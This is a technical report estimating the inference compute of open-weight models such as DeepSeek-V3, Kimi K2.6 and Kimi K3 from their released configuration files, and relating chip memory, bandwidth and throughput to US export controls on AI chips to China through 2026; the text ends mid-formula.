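# Measuring the Inference Compute of Frontier AI Models from Open Weights, and What It Means for Chip Export Controls

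## What open weights, inference compute and chip export controls are

Inference means running a trained AI model. Someone sends a prompt, and chips in a data centre compute an answer. Inference compute is the amount of computing this takes, and it largely determines how many chips an operator needs to serve a given number of users. This report is about how many chips it takes to run a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) and who can find out.

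Only the developer can measure the inference compute of most American frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their flagship models over the internet without releasing the weights. They don't publish the size of these models or the hardware they run on, so outsiders have to guess the compute from prices and response speeds.

Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), which anyone may download and run. These releases usually leave out the training data and code, but they include a short configuration file that describes the model's structure. From this file, an outsider can count the arithmetic operations needed for each word of output. With enough hardware, the outsider can also run the model and time it. The developer still keeps private how it serves the model, including which chips it uses, how many users it serves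 at once and how busy the machines are.

The compute needed to run a model matters for policy because the United States restricts the sale of AI chips to China. Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the restrictions are meant to hinder China's ability both to develop AI models at scale and to run them. Training compute, the total arithmetic used to make a model, is hard for outsiders to estimate. The compute needed to run a model is much easier to estimate if its weights are public.

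### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user types "Why is the sea salty?" and the model answers "Rivers carry dissolved minerals into it."

Software first splits the question into tokens, the units of text that a language model takes in and produces. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and this question is about six tokens, though the exact split differs between models. Each token becomes a list of several thousand numbers, and the chips pass these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, the chips multiply the lists by the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 61 layers and 671 billion parameters.

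A layer has two steps. In the attention step, each token's list takes in information from the tokens before it, which is how "salty" comes to be connected with "sea". In the feed-forward step, a sub-network transforms each token's list separately. Most large open-weight models now split this sub-network into many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. This design is called mixture of experts. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have 256 such experts, and a small routing network picks 8 of them for each token, in addition to one expert that all tokens share. A token therefore uses only about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. These 37 billion are called the active parameters. The rest have to stay in memory because the next token may use them.

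In the first stage, called prefill, the six tokens of the question go through the stack together. Prefill produces a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, here "Rivers". In the next stage, decode, "Rivers" goes through the whole stack by itself to produce "carry", and then "carry" goes through to produce "dissolved". Each token of the answer takes one full pass, and the passes for one answer normally have to happen in order because each depends on the token before. Decode stops when the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

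During decode, the attention step for each new token uses information from every earlier token. To avoid recomputing that information, the system stores two sets of intermediate results for each earlier token, called "keys" and "values", and rereads them at every pass. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the conversation, so it is tiny for a short question but can be large for a user who has pasted in a long contract and discussed it for an hour. Each user needs a separate cache.

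### What limits the chip

The properties of a chip that matter most here are memory capacity (how much data its memory holds), memory bandwidth (how fast it moves data from that memory to its arithmetic units), and FLOP/s (how many FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, it performs per second).

At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 671 gigabytes of memory, but an Nvidia H200 has only 141 gigabytes. An operator must therefore link several chips to serve even one user, and needs more memory for the KV caches.

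Whether computing speed or memory bandwidth limits a chip depends on whether it is doing prefill or decode. As an illustration, consider a hypothetical chip that can hold the entire model, perform 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and read memory at 4 trillion bytes per second. The results below are calculated from these round numbers, not measured. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, which comes to 74 billion FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.

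During decode with one user, the arithmetic for each token takes about 0.07 milliseconds, but fetching the 37 gigabytes of active parameters from memory takes about 9 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the user gets at most about 108 tokens per second. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would nearly double the speed, while doubling its FLOP/s would barely change it.

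Prefilling a prompt of 8,000 tokens on the same chip takes about 590 trillion FLOP, or 0.6 seconds of arithmetic. The chip needs to read the parameters from memory only once for the whole prompt, and even reading all 671 gigabytes takes less than 0.2 seconds, so FLOP/s is the limit.

Operators reduce the arithmetic units' idle time during decode by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads the parameters from memory once for the whole batch. This saves less in a mixture-of-experts model, because different users' tokens use different experts. It also does not apply to the KV caches, which the chip must read separately for each user. Real systems lose further time moving data between chips. The basic asymmetry remains despite these complications, and it matters for export controls because a chip with low FLOP/s can be quite good at decode if its memory is fast.

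### Why inference has become a policy matter

A developer pays for a training run once, but whoever hosts the model pays for inference every time someone uses it. When chatbots answered directly, in a few hundred tokens, each question cost little. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. If, for illustration, a model writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token reply, decode takes 21 times as many passes as the reply alone would.

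Agents add to this. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with other software, where it issues a command, receives the result and issues the next command, perhaps a hundred times for one task. Each round calls the model again, with a growing record of the work so far as the prompt. Caching avoids much of the repeated prefill, but the cache takes up memory. So the number of chips a country or company has limits how many people can use its models and how much work those models can do for each person, as well as what it can train.

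An open-weight model can run outside the country where it was developed. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models. Those tokens were not necessarily generated on chips in China, because an American company can download an open-weight Chinese model and serve it from its own data centre, on hardware that no Chinese company may buy. Chip controls on China restrict Chinese hosts of such a model but not American ones.

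### US chip controls on China, October 2022 to December 2026

Chip export controls are mostly licence requirements, which means a seller needs the government's permission before sending certain goods to certain places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs them.

In October 2022 the US barred sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, as McGuire recounts. The 2022 restrictions were based on both a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links, which it could legally sell to China. DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s.

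In October 2023 BIS closed that route by dropping link speed from the test. The new test used total processing performance (TPP) and a measure of how densely a chip packs that performance. TPP is roughly a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. The H800 now needed a licence, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). TPP does not count memory, and the H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100's 3.35. In December 2024 the US restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in AI chips, when sold as a separate part.

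On April 9, 2025, BIS imposed a licence requirement on the H20 by private letter, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. According to The National Law Review, Nvidia's securities filing is the only public record of the decision. The administration reversed it in July without publishing any document, and sales resumed. The Chinese government refused H20 imports, which McGuire thinks was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips.

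On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). McGuire puts the H200 at more than six times the processing power of the H20. On January 13, 2026, BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips, such as AMD's MI325X, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) lists the main conditions. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US users, the exports may not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them, and the buyer must identify remote users of the chips. The chips must also pass through a US testing laboratory, so that a 25% tariff applies. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would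 allow just under a million H200s into China.

The US administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosure reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Far fewer seem to have reached mainland China, though the figures are incomplete. Beijing was restricting imports, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, but did not say how much of that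 came from H200s.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping these products to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In early December The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) still described the shipments as stopped. The January rule allowing licences remains in place, so the halt is Nvidia's own decision, which it could in principle reverse. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, were never available to Chinese buyers.

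Renting chips abroad is a separate way for Chinese companies to get computing power. The October 2023 rule covered chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly cover a data centre in, say, Malaysia that kept the chips and sold computing time on them to a Chinese company. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres grew up in Southeast Asia to sell computing time in this way. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording prohibited this all along, an interpretation that many of the companies involved probably did not expect.

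BIS released a clearer rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on November 19. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million TPP in total. TechCrunch converts that threshold to about 750 H100s or H200s, a figure repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) and consistent with 16,000 TPP per chip. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licence requirements to advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had never enforced.

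Congress may tighten the controls further. On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose consent was necessary agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of their advanced processors. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law at that point, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

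### The models

A handful of open-weight models supply most of the evidence on inference compute. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Both have 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active) and V4-Flash with 284 billion (13 billion active). Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6 the same month, with about 1 trillion parameters (32 billion active).

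Z.ai, also a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026. It belongs to a line that began with GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised the full weights by July 27. K3's size, like that of the others, can be determined from its configuration file, which lists the number of layers, the number of experts in each and how many of them a token passes through.

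## Counting the work per token from the released files

An open-weight release is a folder of files, and the weights take up nearly all of it. Umans, a company that hosts Kimi K3, reports in its post *Kimi K3 from day zero* that the model's weights come in 96 files totalling about 1.56 terabytes. The folder also contains the configuration file and a model card, in which the developer describes the model and reports its test scores. Some developers add a technical report, as Moonshot did for K3.

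The configuration file is the most dependable description because serving software uses its dimensions to load the weights, and loading fails if the two don't match. The K3 values below come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, and from the configuration entries listed on a page also titled *Kimi K3* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Kimi K3 |
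|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Model card, or the sizes of the matrices in the weight files | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | Model card, or arithmetic from the configuration | 104 billion |
| Numerical precision | Configuration | 4 bits for most experts, more for everything else |
| Attention type | Configuration, layer by layer | 69 layers of one kind, 24 of another |
| KV cache size | Arithmetic from the configuration | Depends on the attention type |
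| Context length (the most tokens the model can handle at once) | Configuration | 1,048,576 tokens |

### How K3 is built

K3 has 93 layers. The first has an ordinary feed-forward network that processes every token. Each of the other 92 uses a mixture of experts, in which a router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token and two shared experts process every token.

In K3, a matrix compresses each token's list from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the routed experts receive it, and another matrix expands their combined result back to 7,168. Moonshot calls its version of this design Stable LatentMoE. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, suggest that the purpose is to limit the data passing between chips. When experts sit on different chips, the chips have to send each token's list to every expert that the router picks. Halving the list let Moonshot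 use 16 experts per token, up from 8 in its earlier K2 models, without increasing that traffic.

Of K3's 93 attention layers, 24 (every fourth layer plus the last) use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced. MLA is a form of full attention, in which each new token can attend to every earlier one, but it stores the earlier tokens' keys and values in compressed form. The other 69 layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of a record of each one. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which compares the attention layouts of many models, puts K3's share of full-attention layers at 24/93, or about a quarter, which is also the most common share among the 2026 models it covers.

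In most models, each layer adds its output to a running total, but K3 also has each layer take a weighted mix of the totals from earlier blocks of 12 layers, a method called Attention Residuals. We can leave this method out of the count because it needs almost no extra parameters, and SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical guide from the developers of a widely used serving program, cites a slowdown of less than 2% on typical work.

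### Why 50 billion became 104 billion

When Moonshot announced K3, it gave the total size and the number of experts per token, but no active-parameter count. Before the weights were released, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated 50 billion active parameters, which matches the total of 2.8 trillion multiplied by the fraction of experts used per token, 16/896. The model card later gave 104 billion.

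The configuration lets us rebuild the larger figure. Each expert consists of three matrices, so its parameter count is 3 × the length of its input list × its internal width (3,072 in K3). A KDA layer consists mainly of five matrices of 7,168 by 12,288, where 12,288 is 96 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) times 128 numbers per head. Three produce the queries, keys and values, one produces a gate on the output, and one combines the heads' results.

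| Part of the model | Calculation | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 × 16 experts × 92 layers | 48.6 |
| Shared experts | 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 × 2 experts × 92 layers | 12.2 |
| Compressing and expanding lists for the routed experts | 2 × 7,168 × 3,584 × 92 layers | 4.7 |
| Router | 7,168 × 896 × 92 layers | 0.6 |
| KDA layers | 5 × 7,168 × 12,288 × 69 layers, plus small gates | 30.6 |
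| MLA layers | about 232 million × 24 layers | 5.6 |
| Feed-forward network of the first layer | 3 × 7,168 × 33,792 | 0.7 |
| Output layer, which scores every possible next token | 7,168 × 163,840 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 104.2 |

Moonshot's model card gives only the total, so the individual terms are calculated from the configuration, with two small assumptions. The first is that the gates controlling how KDA forgets have an inner width of 128, which affects the total by about 0.2 billion. The second is that the output gate in the MLA layers, which accounts for 2.1 billion, is full-sized, as the configuration specifies for KDA.

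The table leaves out the input embedding, a 1.2-billion-parameter matrix that turns each token into a list of numbers. The software only looks up one row of it per token, which adds almost no arithmetic. Including it would bring the total to 105.4 billion. The total without it matches the 104.2 billion that GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* quotes from Moonshot's report, which suggests that Moonshot left it out too.

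The shortcut went wrong because it treats the whole model as routed experts. Routed experts hold about 2.72 trillion of K3's 2.78 trillion parameters, but each token uses fewer than 2% of those experts. Each token also uses practically all of the other 57 billion parameters, which therefore contribute more to the active count than the routed experts do.

The same shortcut underestimates active parameters in other models. It gives about 21 billion for both DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion, and the original Kimi K2, which has 32 billion according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The error is larger for K3 partly because its KDA layers have about 440 million parameters each, nearly twice as many as its MLA layers. Total size is also a poor guide to the work per token. K3 is about 1.7 times as large as DeepSeek V4-Pro but has more than twice as many active parameters.

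### Arithmetic per token

The first formula is

arithmetic per token ≈ 2 × active parameters + attention over earlier tokens

The first term, at two operations per active parameter, is about 208 billion FLOP per token for K3 and 64 billion for Kimi K2.6.

People often leave out the attention term, which is safe for prefill of short prompts but not for decode. In an MLA layer, each head compares the new token with the stored entry of every earlier token, then sums the stored values, weighted by how well each entry matches. This takes roughly 4 × heads × cached numbers per token × earlier tokens FLOP. For K3, with 96 heads and 576 cached numbers per token, the 24 MLA layers need about 40 billion FLOP in an 8,000-token conversation. At 100,000 tokens they need about 500 billion, more than twice as much as the rest of the model. K2.6 has fewer heads but uses MLA in all 61 layers, so its attention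 term is about 70 billion FLOP at 8,000 tokens, slightly more than the 64 billion from its parameters.

In prefill, the software normally expands the compressed keys and values before comparing tokens. This takes more memory, but Chen and colleagues calculate that the comparison itself then needs only about a quarter of the arithmetic. For an 8,000-token prompt, the attention term in K3 is around 5 billion FLOP per token, which is small enough to ignore.

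The KDA layers need hardly any arithmetic beyond multiplying by their parameters. By Chen and colleagues' formula, updating and reading the summaries in all 69 layers takes less than a billion FLOP per token, however long the conversation is.

### Weight memory

The second formula is

weight memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

Parameters in the same model can take different numbers of bytes. K3's routed experts use a 4-bit format called MXFP4, in which each group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. Hugging Face's *kimi k3*, a page describing a shrunken test version of the model, confirms that only the routed experts use this format. The remaining parameters appear to take 16 bits each.

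By those figures, the routed experts take up 1.45 terabytes and the rest of the model about 0.11, for a total of 1.56 terabytes, which matches the size of the download. Multiplying 2.8 trillion parameters by half a byte would give 1.4 terabytes, about 10% too low, and that difference can determine whether the model fits on a given server.

Precision matters more for how much data the chips read per token. Generating one token for a single user requires reading about 26 gigabytes of routed experts and about 111 gigabytes of everything else, or 137 gigabytes in all. The small part of the model that every token uses accounts for four-fifths of that reading. One read of that part can serve all the users in a batch, and an operator could store it at lower precision, at some risk to quality.

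### The KV cache, and Kimi K2.6 as the simple case

For a model with the same kind of attention in every layer, the third formula is

KV cache per token = cached numbers per layer × layers × bytes per number

Kimi K2.6 is such a model. Each MLA layer caches 576 numbers per token, 512 for the compressed keys and values and 64 to help track the token's position. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6*, an analysis of the model's architecture, lists 61 layers. At one byte per number, the cache takes 576 × 61 × 1 = 35,136 bytes per token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses a prompt of 8,000 tokens to represent general requests to K2.6, and the cache for a prompt of that length takes about 280 MB.

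The 576 and the 61 are fixed by the model's design, but the operator chooses to store each number in one byte. Using two bytes would double the cache to about 560 MB, so half as many users would fit in the same cache memory.

### Why the cache formula fails for K3

KDA does not store anything for each token. Every head in a KDA layer has a table of 128 by 128 numbers, which it updates as each token arrives. In SGLang's notation the update is

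Sₜ = (I − β k kᵀ) Diag(α) Sₜ₋₁ + β k vᵀ

Here Sₜ₋₁ and Sₜ are the table before and after the token, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the table unchanged. The head writes the token's value, v, at the place in the table given by its key, k. The model first shrinks each row of the old table by an amount α that it computes for this token. It then replaces some or all of what the table held under k, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much.

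SGLang shows why the table must be able to replace old values with the example of a text that places a man in Beijing and later reports his move to Shanghai. A table that only added new values to old ones would return a blend of the two cities, whereas KDA can overwrite Beijing. But over hundreds of thousands of tokens, many facts share one small table and interfere with each other. The MLA layers compensate by keeping an entry for each token.

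The table stays the same size however long the conversation gets. At 4 bytes per number, storing 128 × 128 numbers for each of 96 heads in 69 layers takes about 434 MB per conversation. SGLang's figure of about 54 MB on each of eight GPUs gives about the same total. The 24 MLA layers add 576 × 24 = 13,824 numbers per token, or about 14 kB at one byte each.

K3 therefore needs more cache than K2.6 for short conversations and less for long ones. With one byte per number for the MLA cache in both models, an 8,000-token conversation takes about 545 MB in K3 and 280 MB in K2.6. Their cache sizes are equal at around 20,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, K3 needs 1.8 GB and K2.6 needs 3.5 GB. SGLang estimates that a million-token conversation would take about 105 GB at two bytes per number if all of K3's layers used MLA, and the real model needs less than a third of that.

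### Why K3's stored cache still grows

These figures describe conversations in progress, but operators also store caches for later use. With this technique, called prefix caching, a new prompt that begins with the same text as an earlier one can skip most of its prefill.

With MLA, any number of requests can share the entries for the first 50,000 tokens of a document, because those entries do not change when more tokens follow. A request that matches only the first 30,000 tokens can use the entries for those 30,000. KDA overwrites its tables at every token, so the software can reuse the tables from token 50,000 only if it copied them before processing the next token. Two requests that continue the same document also can't share one set of tables, because the first would alter it for the second. SGLang keeps a read-only copy and gives each request its own duplicate to overwrite.

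Each copy of the tables takes up 434 MB, so saving one after every token is impractical, and the software has to choose a few points. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, another serving program, describes how vLLM chooses them. It always saves the tables at the end of each prompt, because an agent's next request usually starts by repeating that prompt. It can also save them at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. For text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions, it can save the tables the second time the same opening appears.

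Saving the tables every 32,000 tokens adds about 13.5 kB per token to the stored cache. That is almost as much as the MLA cache takes at one byte per number, so the stored cache grows about twice as fast with length as the 24 MLA layers' cache alone. Wider intervals save memory but leave more tokens to recompute when a new request matches only part of a stored one.

Prompt-end copies can take up even more memory. Chen and colleagues report that the coding-agent sessions they use for testing have a median of 65 turns and 142,000 input tokens per turn. Keeping the tables from all 65 prompts would take about 28 GB, against about 2 GB for the MLA cache of a 142,000-token prompt. Operators can delete the older copies or move them to cheaper memory, so 28 GB is an upper bound. But as Chen and colleagues point out, K3's cache doesn't stay constant in practice, even with a fixed-size memory.

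Each new attention design needs its own formula. The calculation for K3 will not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, for which vLLM has since announced support. K3.1 Pro stores its cache more compactly and adds sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones.

### What the files do not show

Two operators can run the same weights on the same chips at very different speeds, depending on their serving software. SGLang's developers raised K3's speed for a single user from 44.3 to 112.5 tokens per second on eight GPUs through 15 software improvements. When eight GPUs split each layer, each normally holds a full copy of the MLA cache. The developers divided the cache by token position instead, which raised its capacity from about 1.5 million tokens to 12.2 million. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3*, identifies Mooncake as the system behind the company's own service but omits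 its settings.

Increasing the batch size, the number of requests served at once, raises throughput (tokens per second for all users together) and lowers interactivity (tokens per second for each user). Operators can run the same model with large or small batches, and the released files don't include the batch size they choose.

**Draft models.** Many operators speed up decode with a draft model, a small extra model that predicts the next few tokens. The main model checks all the predictions in a single pass and keeps those it accepts. K3's configuration includes no built-in layers for this, but *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes by Diogenes / Oratis, records that Moonshot's technical report describes training a draft model. Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, trained and released another, which made K3 run 3.14 times as fast for a single user in vLLM's tests. If a developer keeps a good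 draft model to itself, an outsider working from the main model's weights alone will underestimate how fast the developer can run it, possibly by a similar factor.

Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems of 64 or more linked accelerators, but it doesn't say which chips it uses to serve its own customers. According to footnotes to its test results, it ran parts of two benchmarks on Nvidia H20s. Moonshot therefore has access to some H20s, though it may not use them to serve customers.

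The work per request depends on the lengths of the prompt and answer and on how much of the prompt is already in the cache. Moonshot claims a cache hit rate above 90% for coding on its own service, a figure only Moonshot can check. If that rate counts tokens, a 100,000-token prompt needs fresh prefill for fewer than 10,000 of them, and the prefill arithmetic, leaving out the attention term, falls from about 21 quadrillion FLOP to about 2 quadrillion.

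## Calculating tokens per second from the model and the chip

A chip can't produce tokens faster than it does their arithmetic, or faster than it fetches the data that the arithmetic needs. The released files give both amounts per token, so we can divide each by the chip's speed and see which takes longer. For each stage of inference,

time = the longer of (FLOP ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

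We take the longer time rather than the sum because chips can load the weights of the next layer while they compute the current one.

In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI used this rule to estimate how many tokens Kimi K2.6 could produce on one GB200 rack, which links 72 Nvidia GPUs. The estimate assumes 8k:1k requests (8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out), 4-bit weights and a KV cache stored at one byte per number.

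| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 32 billion |
| Weights to read | 500 GB (1 trillion parameters at half a byte) |
| KV cache | 35,136 bytes per token |
| Rack arithmetic at 4 bits | 720 PFLOP/s (1 PFLOP is 1,000 trillion FLOP) |
| Rack arithmetic at 8 bits | 360 PFLOP/s |
| Rack memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s |

It is easy to copy the wrong chip speed, because some of NVIDIA's listed figures apply only when the chips can skip zeros in the data. For 4-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA lists 1,440 PFLOP/s for the rack with zero-skipping and 720 PFLOP/s without it. The 720 PFLOP/s listed for 8-bit arithmetic also assumes zero-skipping. SemiAnalysis gives 5 PFLOP/s per GPU for 8-bit work without it, or 360 PFLOP/s for the rack.

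### Prefill

The active parameters take 64 billion FLOP per token, or 512 trillion for the 8,000-token prompt, which the rack finishes in 0.71 ms.

Attention adds a little computing time. Kimi K2.5 has the same architecture as K2.6, and its configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 64 attention heads that work with keys and values of 128 numbers each. A prompt token attends to 4,000 earlier tokens on average, so it needs 2 × (128 + 128) × 4,000 × 64 heads × 61 layers, or about 8 billion FLOP. At the 8-bit speed, attention takes 0.18 ms for the whole prompt. This brings the total to 0.89 ms per user, which Epoch AI rounds to 1 ms.

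During prefill, the rack loads the 500 GB of weights once for the whole batch, which takes 0.87 ms, and writes 280 MB of KV cache for each user, which takes 0.0005 ms. For one user, the arithmetic takes about as long as the data movement. For 100 users, the arithmetic takes 89 ms and the data movement still takes less than 1 ms, so arithmetic limits prefill at any batch size an operator would use.

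### Decode

The rack must read the weights again for every decode pass. One read takes 0.868 ms, so the reads for an answer's 1,000 passes take 868 ms in total. The whole batch shares that time.

A small batch leaves some experts unused, but if each token picked 8 of K2.6's 384 experts at random, 100 users would use about 88% of them in every pass, and 300 users would use nearly all of them.

Reading the KV cache takes additional time for each user. The conversation grows from 8,000 to 9,000 tokens during the answer and averages 8,500, so the cache averages 299 MB. Reading it 1,000 times takes 0.52 ms per user.

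The arithmetic takes less time. Each token needs 64 billion FLOP for the parameters and about 76 billion for attention, which together take 0.30 ms per user for the 1,000 tokens.

Reading the weights takes 868 ms per batch, and each user adds 0.52 ms of reading but only 0.30 ms of arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits decode at every batch size. With 870 users, the rack would read for about 1,320 ms and compute for about 260 ms, leaving its arithmetic units idle for four-fifths of the stage.

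### Chunked prefill, and why throughput stops rising

Since prefill leaves the memory idle and decode leaves the arithmetic units idle, operators run them together. In chunked prefill, the software cuts new users' prompts into pieces and adds a piece to each decode pass. The chips process new prompts while they wait for the data needed for current answers.

If the overlap is perfect, the time for a batch is the longer of all the arithmetic and all the reading. Epoch AI gives the following, where B is the number of users:

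time in ms = the longer of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

With few users, the 869 ms spent reading weights dominates, and adding users raises throughput by spreading that time over more tokens. The two expressions are equal at 869 users. Beyond that point, arithmetic is the limit. Every new user adds 1.5 ms, so each user waits longer while the rack stays at 1,000 tokens per 1.5 ms, or about 667,000 tokens per second.

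Some of the post's intermediate figures don't agree with each other. The right-hand column below is a recalculation from the same inputs.

| Quantity | Epoch AI's post | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Average conversation length in decode | 8,500 tokens, but the stated formula gives 4,500 | 8,500 |
| Cache read per user and pass | 265 MiB | 299 MB |
| Decode arithmetic per user | 0.3 ms, later 0.5 ms | 0.30 ms |
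| Total arithmetic per user | 1.5 ms | 1.19 ms |
| Users at which throughput stops rising | 869 | about 1,300 |
| Highest throughput, tokens per second | 667,000 from the formula, 610,000 and 640,000 in the text | 840,000 |

The post's formula for average length halves the sum of the prompt and the answer. It should add half the answer to the whole prompt, which gives the 8,500 that Epoch AI uses. The 265 figure matches a cache of 512 numbers per layer and leaves out the 64 that track position. Neither error changes the result much. Using 0.5 ms for decode where the formulas give 0.3 ms matters more, and accounts for much of the difference between 869 and 1,300 users.

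The highest throughput is also lower in practice because each user has a separate cache, so the software can't easily merge one user's prompt with another user's answer in the attention step and runs those calculations separately. Epoch AI says in a footnote that its final numbers allow for this. If only the multiplications by the weights overlap, each user takes 0.80 ms for those, 0.18 ms for attention in prefill and 0.52 ms for cache reads in decode. The total is 1.50 ms, or about 670,000 tokens per second, and throughput levels off at about 1,090 users. The post's figures of 610,000 and 640,000 are within 10% of this.

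Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, uses the same rule in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, and arrives at a batch of 2,000 to 3,000. He considers only decode, ignores the KV cache and finds the batch size at which reading the weights takes as long as multiplying by them. That batch size is about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. The 300 depends on the chip and has changed little between Nvidia generations. Pope assumes a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek's model, but DeepSeek-V3's actual ratio is 18, which would put the batch above 5,000. The same formula gives nearly 10,000 for K2.6.

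This is far more than Epoch AI's 869 because an 8k:1k request has eight prompt tokens for each answer token. Processing the prompt tokens fills the idle time long before the batch reaches 10,000 users.

### Speculative decoding

Operators can also make fewer passes by using a draft model, as described earlier. This is called speculative decoding.

Checking the draft model's guesses against the main model keeps the quality of the answer the same, because the resulting text follows exactly the same probabilities as if the main model had written it alone. If the draft model gave a guessed token probability q and the main model gives it probability p, the software keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the main model's probabilities minus the draft model's, with negative values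 set to zero and the rest rescaled to sum to one.

If the main model accepts each guess with probability α, and the draft model makes γ guesses, then one pass yields on average

(1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α) tokens

With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, this is 2.95 tokens, close to the threefold increase in decode throughput that Epoch AI assumes for the best current implementations.

Each pass of the main model reads the weights and caches once, no matter how many guessed tokens it checks, so reading per output token falls to a third. Arithmetic per output token rises slightly because the main model also processes the guesses it rejects. Prefill doesn't benefit, so Epoch AI puts the total gain at 1.6 to 2 times.

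The gain from speculative decoding depends on the batch size. If prefill and decode run one after the other, the recalculated times give a gain of 1.6 to 2 times for batches of roughly 400 to 1,200 users. If they overlap perfectly, throughput triples at 100 users but does not increase at 1,300, where arithmetic was already the limit. With perfect overlap, speculative decoding lets the rack approach its highest throughput with about 260 users instead of 1,300, and each user receives tokens much faster.

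### The time chips spend exchanging results

Epoch AI's formula gives each of 869 users about 770 tokens per second. Moonshot's own K2.6 service delivers around 35, according to the same post. Moonshot may well choose a slower setting to save money, but the formula also leaves out communication between the chips, which Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, had modelled a year earlier. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, writes the time per token as

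latency + transfer time + the longer of arithmetic time and reading time

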